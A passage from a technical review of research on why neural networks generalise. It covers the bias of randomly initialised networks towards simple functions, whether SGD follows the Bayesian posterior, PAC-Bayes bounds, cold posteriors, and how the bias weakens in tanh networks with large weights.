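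Most of that range is extrapolated. Ten billion draws cannot measure a probability much below 10^-10, which the formula reaches at a rank of about 110 million, so the counts cover roughly eight orders of magnitude. The width of the range does not depend on the fit, however. The average probability over all 2^128 functions is 3 × 10^-39, so if the most common function has a probability near 1%, the rarest must be at least 36 orders of magnitude below it. The extrapolation adds the shape of the curve in between, which matters because under Zipf's law the first 110 million functions hold only about a fifth of the total probability. The typical random network therefore computes a function too rare to rank, and whether such functions are mostly simple depends on how many complex ones there are.

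Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated each function's probability from 10^8 draws and plotted it against the function's Lempel-Ziv score. They dropped functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance gives an estimate of 10^-8 even when the true probability is far lower. All the common functions had low scores, and the highest probability at each score fell roughly exponentially as the score rose, as the bound predicts. The pattern persisted when they replaced Lempel-Ziv with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, or with measures of how often a change in the input changes the output. None of these measures uses the network, so the agreement is not an artefact of the code used in the derivation.

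Images are harder, because there are so many possible labellings that none is likely to come up twice. A later summary of this research, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, describes an intermediate case in which a network sorts 100 handwritten digits from MNIST into two groups. There are about 10^30 possible labellings, yet in 10^7 draws the most common one had a probability of about 0.05.

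For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities instead of counting. An infinitely wide network with random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a random function whose outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. They drew 250 sets of weights for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded how each labelled the images, and used the Gaussian process to estimate each labelling's probability. The probabilities fell steeply as the critical sample ratio rose.

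This is the weakest of the sampling results. It rests on only 250 of the 2^1000 possible labellings, on probabilities from a Gaussian process approximation, and on a measure of complexity that gives the highest possible score to a function that copies one bit. The approximation agreed well with direct counts, but in a test on only ten images. On sets of 1,000 inputs, two ways of calculating the probabilities gave logarithms that differed by less than about 10%, which for a probability of 10^-100 means a difference of up to ten orders of magnitude.

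The same method gave a check on the account of random labels. For training sets of 10,000 images sorted into two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S), the probability that random weights fit the whole set, while replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, on three image datasets and two architectures. True labels therefore occupy far more of weight space than random labels on the same images. (The quantity matters for another reason: it enters a guarantee on test error called the PAC-Bayes bound.)

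These experiments could not vary the bias to see how generalisation changed. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2018 paper, identifies this as the earlier work's weakness. With ReLU units, changing the spread of the weights barely changes the prior, so some other property of the network might have produced the good performance.

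### What has been proved

Two sets of theorems from the same period prove that random networks are biased, which the compression argument cannot do, but neither set is about Kolmogorov complexity.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* starts with the perceptron, the simplest neural network. A perceptron multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Let t be the number of inputs, out of 2^n, for which the output is 1. If reversing the sign of any weight leaves the probability distribution of the weights unchanged, then t takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with probability 2^-n.

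The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. For example, with two input bits, the first weight might be the larger in size. If both weights are positive, the inputs 01, 10 and 11 all give a positive sum, so t = 3. If only the first is positive, 01 gives a negative sum, so t = 2. If only the second is positive, 01 is the only input that gives a positive sum, so t = 1. If both are negative, t = 0. In general, each of the 2^n patterns of signs gives a different t, and all the patterns are equally likely.

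For a perceptron with seven-bit inputs, each value of t from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. The chance that at most 13 of the 128 answers differ from the majority is therefore 27/128, about 21%. If all functions were equally likely, t would cluster around 64, and that chance would be less than 10^-20. Functions this lopsided have low entropy, a measure that is 1 when half the answers are 1 and falls to 0 when all the answers are the same. They can also be described fairly briefly, by stating the common answer and listing the exceptions.

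That description is a lookup table with a default, and the theorem is not enough to support the argument about overfitting in this case. The rule that copies the last bit outputs 1 on half the inputs, so its entropy is 1, the maximum. The lookup table that fits the same 64 examples outputs 1 on only 32 inputs, so its entropy is about 0.81. A bias towards low entropy alone would favour the overfit table over the rule.

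Networks also seem to favour simple functions over complex ones with the same t, though the evidence comes from sampling. Among perceptron functions with t = 64, the seven most common in a random sample each copied a single input bit. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained networks on targets with equal numbers of ones and zeros, and test error still rose with the target's complexity. The bias among functions with equal t was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, so it depends on details that the entropy theorem ignores.

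A further theorem shows that, in the limit of infinite width, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the function a random network computes, and normally lowers it, at least when the constant offsets are absent or large enough. In very deep networks, the two constant functions, always 0 and always 1, together have nearly all the probability. The bias toward low entropy disappears, however, in a perceptron without an offset if the input bits are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Such a perceptron gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so t is always half the number of inputs and the perceptron can't compute any low-entropy function.

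De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied a different property, how much of the input has to change before the answer changes. They proved that for a random ReLU network on strings of n bits, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away when n is large. If one flips bits in random order instead, the expected number of flips needed to change the answer grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. For strings of 1,000 bits, the lower bound on the average nearest distance is nearly five flips, and the expected number of random flips is about 330. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, the nearest distance is one flip and the expected number of random flips is two.

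This is because each bit contributes little to the sum. Flipping one bit changes the network's output, before rounding to 0 or 1, by at most about 2/√n of the output's typical size. Random flips partly cancel, so h of them change the output by about √h times as much as one does, and it takes around n/4 flips before the change is as large as the output itself. Choosing the flips that change the output most takes far fewer, so the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently grows only like √(n/ln n).

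The proofs treat the network as a Gaussian process, which is exact only at infinite width, although simulations with two hidden layers matched the predicted constant for the nearest distance to within 1.5%. The proofs also concern long strings. For seven-bit strings, the formula gives a distance of less than one bit flip, which is no constraint, so the proofs do not explain the results on the toy problem.

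A function can be insensitive to bit flips without being simple, or the reverse. De Palma and colleagues give parity as an example of a simple function that is sensitive. It has a very short program, but a single flip always changes its answer, so its probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. A function that copies one input bit has the same problem on long strings, because flipping that bit always changes its answer. They also say that every function with their property has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it is low only relative to the maximum of 2^n bits. For example, a table could answer 1 to a million random 1,000-bit strings and 0 to everything else. A typical string is more than 400 flips from the nearest listed one, so on average the function is extremely insensitive, yet it takes nearly a billion bits to describe. The theorem still counts against such a table because it applies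 to each input separately, including the listed ones, and a wide random network is unlikely to give a string the opposite answer from all its neighbours.

A theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity would need a lower bound as well as an upper bound on each function's share of weight space. The lower bound would show that every function with a short program occupies a correspondingly large share. Parity shows that no simple version of this theorem can be true for networks of fixed depth. For networks that can run any program, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) comes close to one half of it. The paper studies transformers (the architecture behind language models) that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. As functions grow more complex, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function f becomes proportional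 to K(f)/log2 K(f).

That identifies the smallest network for each function but not how much of weight space the function fills. Musat's partial results for random weights were negative. As the network grows, independent random weights either almost never give a network with small total weight or almost always give one that never produces any output. In the first case, the resulting prior over functions is still unknown. Ebtekar and colleagues also list as an open question whether the bias of weight space extends to all short programs.

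## 2020 to 2026: whether training follows the prior

P(f) describes networks before training. Suppose that two functions, f and g, both fit the training set S, and that f occupies a millionth of weight space and g a billionth. Randomly drawn weights then produce f a thousand times as often as g. But nearly every SGD run starts outside both regions, and the gradients determine where it ends up. They could lead nine runs in ten to g and the tenth to f, even though g's region is a thousand times smaller.

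The probability that SGD ends at f is therefore a sum over starting points:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫ P(training from θ ends at f) P_par(θ) dθ.

The starting points that lead to f make up its basin of attraction. Nothing in the definitions makes P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) agree.

Training from random starts and selecting random draws that fit the data give exactly the same distribution in linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a model with two weights has to satisfy w1 + w2 = 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so it corrects the sum and leaves the difference w1 − w2 unchanged. If the weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve, their sum and difference are independent. Selecting the draws with the right sum therefore doesn't change the distribution of the difference either. A deep network is not linear in its weights,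 so this proof does not cover it in general.

Another argument concerns training with random noise added at every step. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives that, with the right kind of noise, the weights keep moving indefinitely and the time they spend in each region eventually matches a Bayesian posterior. Ordinary SGD has a different kind of noise and stops much sooner. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training forever with noise, and then reducing the noise to zero, need not give the same result as training forever without noise, because a run without noise can stay trapped near where it started.

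Mingard and colleagues offer an argument they call heuristic. If some functions occupy regions of parameter space many orders of magnitude larger than others do, the basins of attraction would have to be extremely distorted for training to favour the functions with smaller regions. On this argument, training should follow the prior only when the prior strongly favours some of the fitting functions over others.

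### A million training runs

In 2020, Mingard and colleagues estimated both distributions for the same network and data. Their main experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits, labelled odd or even, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They recorded each trained network's answers on 100 test images as a string of 100 bits. Each of the 2^100 possible strings, about 10^30, counts as one function that fits S.

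They estimated P_SGD(f|S) as the share of training runs that ended at f. For each run, they drew random weights, trained with SGD until the network first classified all the training images correctly, and recorded the string. They discarded runs that never reached 100% training accuracy. The main experiment used a million runs, and most of the others used between 10^4 and 10^6.

They could not estimate P_B(f|S) the same way, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels. Instead, they used the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network, where a standard formula gives the distribution of the 100 test outputs given the training outputs. They drew a million samples from it, converted positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0, and counted how often each string occurred. The formula needs numerical targets, so they used −1 and +1, allowed a little noise, and trained the networks on the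 squared distance from the same targets. The resulting probability differs slightly from P_B(f|S) as defined earlier, which requires only the correct labels.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both distributions. Each of these functions typically had probabilities under SGD and the Gaussian process that were within a factor of ten of each other, although the average probability over all 10^30 functions is only 10^-30. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples.

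The Gaussian process result matters even without the comparison. It involves no gradient descent, so the prior alone is enough to get more than 98% of the test images right. (Later experiments with random search, which draws the weights of real networks until they fit, test this without the approximation.)

The comparison is meant to show that SGD generalises for the same reason, but the 913 shared functions are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. Any two good classifiers will tend to fail on the same badly written digits. Mingard and colleagues found that error rates varied by orders of magnitude between images, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Ten hard images, each sometimes classified correctly and sometimes not, are enough to produce 2^10 = 1,024 functions. Much of the agreement could therefore come from SGD and the Gaussian process tending to misclassify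 the same few images.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the seven-bit problem without a Gaussian process. They drew random weights for the small network 10^10 times and kept the draws that gave the right answer on 32 chosen inputs. The probabilities of the functions among these draws correlated with those from SGD and were of similar size. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, SGD roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, but it covers only fairly simple targets, because random weights would have fitted more complex ones too rarely. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier tried a target with a Lempel-Ziv score of 84, using a Gaussian process for the posterior. They found close agreement with some scatter, but they tested two variants of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero training error on that target.

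### How the prior beats the number of bad functions

Of the 2^100 possible strings, 4,950 have exactly two errors and about 10^29 have exactly 50. For the 50-error functions to have less total probability than the two-error functions, the average 50-error function must be at least 2 × 10^25 times less probable than the average two-error function.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the network gets each image wrong independently with probability 1.6%. Each additional error then makes a function about 61 times less probable, so a function with 50 errors is about 10^89 times less probable than one with no errors. There are only 10^29 ways to choose the 50 errors, so the total probability of making exactly 50 is around 10^-61. Real images differ in difficulty, so the true numbers will differ too.

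Mingard and colleagues checked the pattern on the real network, where the probabilities were far too small to estimate by counting. They used expectation propagation, which approximates an intractable distribution with a normal one. For each number of errors, they picked 20 random sets of test images, flipped the correct answers on them, and estimated the posterior probability of the resulting functions. The average log probability fell almost linearly as errors increased, and steeply enough that low-error functions dominated even after accounting for the number of functions at each error level. Functions with more errors also had higher critical sample ratios, so by that measure the less probable functions were more complex.

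The estimates should add up to 1 over all functions, but they added up to about 0.1. This roughly tenfold error hardly matters next to a factor of 10^25. A bigger concern is that 20 random sets of errors could easily miss an unusually probable function, such as one whose errors follow a pattern. The direct samples partly address this concern, because a function with a posterior probability well above one in a million should have appeared among the million draws.

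### Where the agreement weakens

Nobody has measured P_SGD(f|S) for an individual high-error function. A million runs cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-9 from one of 10^-90, and Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same steep decline. However, SGD's average error limits the combined probability of all high-error functions, which matters more for overfitting. If SGD averages 1.88% error, at most 4% of its runs can get half or more of the test images wrong.

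The experiments also had to be small. All the tasks had two classes, and no test set had more than 100 examples, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. The networks were wide so that the Gaussian process would describe them well.

With cross-entropy loss, every estimate of P_B(f|S) relies on expectation propagation, which tends to underestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues therefore rescaled the estimates to add up to 1. The scaling factor was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for a small set of radar measurements, and 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. After a correction of 115,000, the similarity in size between the estimates and the optimiser's probabilities means little. The remaining evidence is that functions the optimiser found more often also tended to have higher estimates.

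The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. On 50 test images, SGD's average error was 13.4% and the Gaussian process's was 5.80%. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the SGD runs, so about three quarters of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process sample. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the posterior's weaker bias when labels are noisy, which fits their heuristic argument. But overfitting is also a serious risk when labels are noisy, and here SGD made more than twice as many errors as the Gaussian process.

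Small training sets had a similar effect. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, the functions in the Gaussian process sample made up only about 40% of what Adagrad, a variant of SGD, found. Premise 5, that training roughly follows the prior, therefore has the strongest support when the labels are clean and plentiful.

The choice of optimiser also matters. The table gives average test errors for four optimisers on the odd-or-even task with cross-entropy loss. All four are variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

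| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |

The network, data and prior are the same in every row, so the prior cannot explain why one error rate is 2.6 times another. When training with Adam continued for 64 more passes after the network had fit the data, the error at batch size 128 fell from 2.20% to 1.73%, and Adam's probabilities moved closer to the Bayesian estimates.

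Mingard and colleagues treat these differences as second-order effects, because guessing would give an error of 50%. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser changes what kind of solution a network learns, and that engineers should choose an optimiser for the kind of solution it produces, much as they choose an architecture. Errors between 1% and 3% on an easy task are consistent with both views.

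### Bayesian networks of ordinary width

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported results that seem to conflict with the Gaussian process studies. They sampled the posterior of networks of ordinary width, using a form of training with added noise, and averaged the sampled networks' predictions. The average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, both for ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and for a text network on film reviews.

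Raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with T below 1, improved the predictions. This amounts to counting every training example 1/T times and narrowing the prior. On CIFAR-10, predictions averaged over this posterior were still better than SGD's at T = 1/10,000. T acts as a temperature, so the improvement at low T is called the cold posterior effect.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. A typical ResNet-20 with random weights put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, and changing the spread of the weights did not remove the effect. They regard such lopsided functions as a sign of a poor prior, whereas the Oxford group counts them as evidence of a helpful bias towards simplicity.

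They also tested whether SGD's advantage came from its starting point. They trained ResNet-20 with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to SGD. The network regained the accuracy of ordinary SGD training, so the sampling had not destroyed whatever SGD needed from the initial weights.

Part of the conflict comes from using different posteriors. At T = 1, the posterior of Wenzel and colleagues includes networks that get some training labels wrong, while P_B(f|S) excludes them. Lowering T favours networks that fit the data, and Mingard and colleagues describe their own all-or-nothing likelihood as a "low temperature" version of the usual loss. Poor predictions at T = 1 therefore show that "SGD is roughly Bayesian" can be false for another reasonable posterior, but they do not refute premise 5.

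Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is more exact but needs far more computation. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million SGD passes through the data. At T = 1, the averaged predictions of 720 sampled networks were more accurate than those of a single SGD network or an ensemble of 50. They attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, and the effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in the earlier code.

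Later work did not settle on one cause of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports producing the effect with any one of three factors: curation (selecting which examples enter the dataset), data augmentation or the prior. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions for the effect have been hard to identify.

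Averaging usually improves predictions, so the fact that an average of 720 networks beat SGD is little evidence for or against premise 5. Ensembles of separately trained networks are a fairer comparison, and Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensembles' predictions differed measurably from the posterior's. On heavily corrupted test images, even a single SGD network did better than the average over the posterior. Training and posterior sampling can both generalise well on ordinary test images without producing the same distribution of functions.

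### A guarantee based on P(S)

If training does follow the prior, one can turn P(S), the probability that random weights fit the whole training set, into a limit on test error. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a result from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees for learners that choose functions at random from some distribution:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here ε is the average error, on new examples, of functions drawn from P_B(f|S), and m is the number of training examples. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. It applies to two-class problems for which the network can express a perfect solution. It resembles the classical guarantee for a fixed list of functions, but ln(1/P(S)) replaces the logarithm of the number of functions. A network can express any number of overfit functions without weakening the guarantee, as long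 as a large enough share of weight space fits S.

For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits sorted into two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained an error bound of 13.4%. With δ = 5%, this corresponds to a P(S) of about 10^-619, which is tiny but large enough to guarantee that the network does better than guessing. The first term is ln(10^619) ≈ 1,425 and the second is ln(20,000/0.05) ≈ 12.9. Dividing their sum by 9,999 gives 0.144, so ε is 1 − e^−0.144 ≈ 13.4%. If all labellings were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^-10,000, or about 10^-3,010, and the same steps would give a bound of 50.1%, no better than guessing.

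The measured error was 2.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the same network had an error of 7.1% and a bound of 17.5%. On CIFAR-10, it had an error of 32.0% and a bound of 48.5%. Randomising more of the labels raised both the error and the bound.

The theorem applies to functions drawn from the posterior, but the measured errors come from trained networks. To connect them, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", which is a strong form of premise 5. The match between bounds and errors supports this assumption only indirectly. The MNIST bound is nearly six times the measured error, so SGD could depart considerably from the posterior and its error could still stay below the bound.

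### Whether training forgets its starting weights

If the prior shapes the final function, some trace of the untrained network's bias should survive training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues looked for such a trace by varying the size of the starting weights. They trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with 25 starting scales, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. Every run started with a low learning rate of 0.001. For each combination of optimiser and batch size, they measured the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales.

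With plain SGD and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. The gap was 26.5 percentage points for SGD, compared with 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon, a recent optimiser. Training SGD for 5,000 passes instead of 300 hardly changed its gap.

A model with two weights illustrates why long training may not help. Its output is abx, where a and b are the weights and x is the input. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so a² − b² stays constant. The final weights therefore depend on the starting ones, however long training runs. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially, and larger steps also change it.

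Das and colleagues propose measuring forgetting by accumulated regularisation instead of training time. For weight decay of strength λ, this is λ times the sum of the learning rates used. In runs with batches of 128, a total of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points between the smallest and largest scales, while a total of 4.7 reduced it to less than one point. A standard recipe for SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, reached 94.2% accuracy with a gap of 0.0 points.

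They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map. Their experiment does not show this, because it varied only the scale of the weights and never measured P(f). These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant should hardly change the function. P(f) would then be nearly the same at every starting scale, and a training recipe that makes the scale irrelevant could still preserve the preference for simple functions.

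The low-learning-rate runs are more of a problem for premise 5. If P(f) barely depends on the scale of the starting weights, then P_B(f|S) barely does either, so it cannot explain a drop of 26.5 points. The scale does affect training, because a step of a given size changes larger weights proportionally less. Evidently, SGD can fit the same data from ordinary-looking random weights and reach much worse functions than it does from smaller weights. Even so, the worst average, 58.6%, is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

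## 2019 to 2025: whether the bias outweighs the number of complex functions

The compression bound limits the probability of each function, but the total probability of many improbable functions can still be high. The bound therefore does not settle premise 4, that the bias towards simple functions outweighs the number of complex ones.

Whether the bias outweighs the number of complex functions depends on the complexity distribution P(K), the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K. It equals the number of functions with that complexity times their average probability. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit. If P(f) halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and P(K) is the same at every level of complexity. With an ideal measure of complexity on the seven-bit problem, functions of up to 64 bits would then have about half of the total probability,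 compared with only 2^-64 if all functions were equally probable.

The doubling follows from a counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity, but the experiments use Lempel-Ziv scores. Simple strings are too rare to count by random sampling, so Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Typical Strings*, used random walks instead. Each walk flips one bit at a time and rejects any flip that would take the string's complexity above a ceiling. They ran many walks at once, each with a lower ceiling than the last, and recorded how often each walk visited strings that also met the next lower ceiling. Multiplying these fractions gave the share of strings below each ceiling. For ten lengths between 64 and 640 bits, including the 128 bits of the toy problem, the number of strings grew roughly as 2^K, where K is the Lempel-Ziv score.

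### How steep the bias has to be

A small calculation shows how much the balance between the bias and the number of complex functions depends on the steepness of the bias. It is only an illustration, because it assumes a penalty for each function instead of measuring a network.

Take the seven-bit problem with 64 training inputs. Let C(n, e) be the number of ways to choose e things out of n, and suppose that a function with e wrong answers takes log2 C(128, e) more bits to describe than the target. Suppose also that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α sets the steepness of the bias. A particular function with e errors is then C(128, e)^α times less probable than the target. If it fits S, all its errors are on the 64 unseen inputs, and there are C(64, e) functions like that. Together, relative to the target, they have the weight

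C(64, e) / C(128, e)^α.

| Wrong answers on the 64 unseen inputs | Number of functions | Total weight if α = 1 | Total weight if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2,016 | 0.25 | 22 |
| 8 | 4.4 × 10^9 | 0.003 | 3,700 |
| 19 | 8.7 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^-7 | 59,000 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^-12 | 1,500 |

With α = 1, the weights for all values of e add up to about 1.98. Networks with random parameters that fit S therefore compute exactly the target about half the time, and they get one unseen input wrong on average.

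In the formula, α = 1 gives a flat distribution, in which the functions with e errors have the same total prior probability for every e, counting those that don't fit S. The weight in the table is the fraction of these functions that fit S. This fraction is small when e is large because the training data rule out nearly all functions with many errors.

With α = 0.5, the most likely number of errors is 19, an error rate of 30%. The target is still about 10^15 times as probable as any particular function with 32 errors, but random weights that fit S would give the target only about once in 700,000 draws. Overfitting is almost certain because there are so many overfit functions, even though each one is extremely improbable.

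Functions with errors start to outweigh the target well before α gets that low. Those with one error do so as soon as α falls below 6/7, and at α = 0.8 the most likely number of errors is three. Extra data can partly make up for a weak bias. If we reveal 100 answers instead of 64 and keep α at 0.5, the most likely result is four errors on the 28 unseen inputs, or 14%.

The calculation leaves out functions whose errors follow a pattern, which have shorter descriptions. It also gives no information about the value of α for a real network.

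### Networks with little or no bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues had sampled only networks with ReLU units. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the sampling with erf units, whose S-shaped curve is close to tanh. They kept the two hidden layers of 40 units, wrote the input bits as −1 and +1, and drew 10,000 networks of each kind. One function accounted for more than 10% of the ReLU networks, but no function came up twice among the erf networks with a weight variance of 4.

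Ten thousand draws are too few to distinguish a weak bias from no bias, so Yang and Salman also calculated the distribution for infinitely wide networks. If each input bit is −1 or +1, any function is a sum of products of input bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. A product's degree is the number of bits in it. The degree-0 product is a constant, each degree-1 product copies a single bit, and the degree-7 product is parity. In a very wide network with random weights, the coefficients are independent random numbers whose variance depends only on the degree. Yang and Salman treat functions made mostly of low-degree products as simple.

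For a ReLU network with weight and offset variances of 2, the constant term accounted for more than 80% of the variance, so a typical network gives nearly the same output for every input. For a 32-layer erf network with a weight variance of 4 and no offsets, the products of even degree vanished and those of odd degree all had the same variance. Such a network gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, but all 2^64 functions with this symmetry are equally probable, so it has no bias towards simplicity among them.

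Yang and Salman proved that every fully connected network has a weak form of the bias. Among even degrees, and separately among odd degrees, the variance of a single coefficient never increases with the degree. But this result allows all the variances to be equal, and it applies only to individual products. With seven inputs, there are seven products of degree 1 and 35 of degree 3, so if the variances are equal, the more complicated group has five times as much variance in total.

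A strong bias is not best for every target. When Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks on polynomials of 128 input bits, the depth that gave the lowest error increased with the degree of the polynomial. They found that as depth increases, complicated products' share of the variance rises and then falls. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise concludes that an architecture favours a particular level of complexity, which is low with popular components such as ReLU but need not be.

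### Turning the bias down

These results suggested weakening the bias on purpose and measuring the effect on generalisation, which could not be done with ReLU networks. Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using the seven-bit problem and a network with ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units each. They varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8.

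When the weights are large, most tanh units are near one end of their range, and a small change in their input can flip them to the other end. Each layer then tends to push similar inputs further apart, and after many layers the network can produce unrelated outputs for inputs that differ in one bit, which is called the chaotic regime. When the weights are small and the offsets are large, the layers pull all inputs together. In an appendix to the preprint, Mingard and colleagues show that as width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs on different inputs become independent, so all 2^128 functions are equally probable. They could not calculate how quickly the bias fades as these three quantities grow, so they measured it.

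They drew 100 million sets of weights. At σ_w = 1, the prior was very close to that of a ReLU network, and P(K) was nearly flat across Lempel-Ziv scores. So as complexity increased, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions rose, which corresponds to α = 1 in the example above. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rose exponentially with complexity. They found the same contrast when they measured complexity by entropy or by the size of a logical expression for the function.

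The network with σ_w = 8 is still strongly biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^-39, so each has a probability of about 3 × 10^-14. The number of functions grows by about 38 orders of magnitude from the simplest to the most complex. If the probability falls steadily by 25 orders of magnitude over the same range, α is about 0.65. In the worked example, that would make 12 wrong answers out of 64 the most likely result.

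The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation, because at σ_w = 8 no function came up twice in 100 million draws. The researchers fitted a line to the part of P(K) that they could measure, extended it to the simplest functions, and divided by the estimated number of functions at each level. Results from a smaller problem support this method. There are only about 4.3 billion functions of five bits, so the simplest ones appeared in the sample even at σ_w = 8, and P(K) again rose exponentially.

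The flat distribution does not depend on a precise choice of σ_w. With ten layers, P(K) stayed roughly flat for σ_w below 1 and began to change noticeably only at 1.5. The compression bound cannot explain why the bias toward simple functions and the greater number of complex functions cancel so closely, because it sets no lower limit on P(f).

### Training the networks

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network to see whether the difference in P(K) carried over. For each of a range of targets, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs. They used a variant of SGD and stopped as soon as the network fitted the training set.

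On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made far more errors on the other 64 inputs than the σ_w = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically found functions more complex than the target. Both kinds of network can represent the target and both fitted the training data perfectly, so the gap can't be explained by a difference in what they can represent or in training error.

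The choice of simple targets makes this result a little less informative than it seems. The researchers generated the targets by shuffling strings with a chosen number of ones, and nearly all the simple strings this produces are lopsided, with mostly zeros or mostly ones. Random networks are known to favour lopsided functions, so a bias towards low entropy might explain part of the success. For some later tests, they therefore used repeating patterns with equal numbers of zeros and ones.

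Those tests included five-bit functions, with 16 of the 32 answers revealed. The σ_w = 1 networks learned the repeating pattern 0011, which copies the second-to-last input bit. They did worse on the pattern 1001, which outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal, although its description is about as short. This function had never appeared in 100 million random draws. On parity, the networks did worse than guessing. A flat P(K) gives simple functions a large share of the probability as a group, but does not guarantee a large share for every simple function. With seven bits and 100 revealed answers, the networks learned both the 1001 pattern and parity, so enough data can overcome a low prior probability in these cases.

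Mingard and colleagues also compared the networks with a learner that has a hard limit on complexity. They revealed 100 answers and listed all 2^28 (about 270 million) functions that fit them. The learner picks at random from the listed functions within the limit. If the limit is below the target's complexity, usually no function within it fits the data. The error is lowest when the limit equals the target's complexity, and it rises roughly linearly as the limit increases further. The classical bound on error for a fixed list of functions also rises roughly linearly with the limit, because its main term is the logarithm of the number of functions, and there are about 2^K functions below a limit of K.

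The researchers then applied the same limit to trained networks by discarding every run that ended at a function above it. For σ_w = 1, raising the limit past the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because training rarely reached the additional functions. In 10,000 runs, the σ_w = 1 networks found no function with a complexity score much above 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks found none much below 70. The σ_w = 1 network does about as well as a learner with the right limit, even though it isn't given the target's complexity. With σ_w = 8, the additional functions cause overfitting, as classical theory predicts.

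### Predicting what training finds

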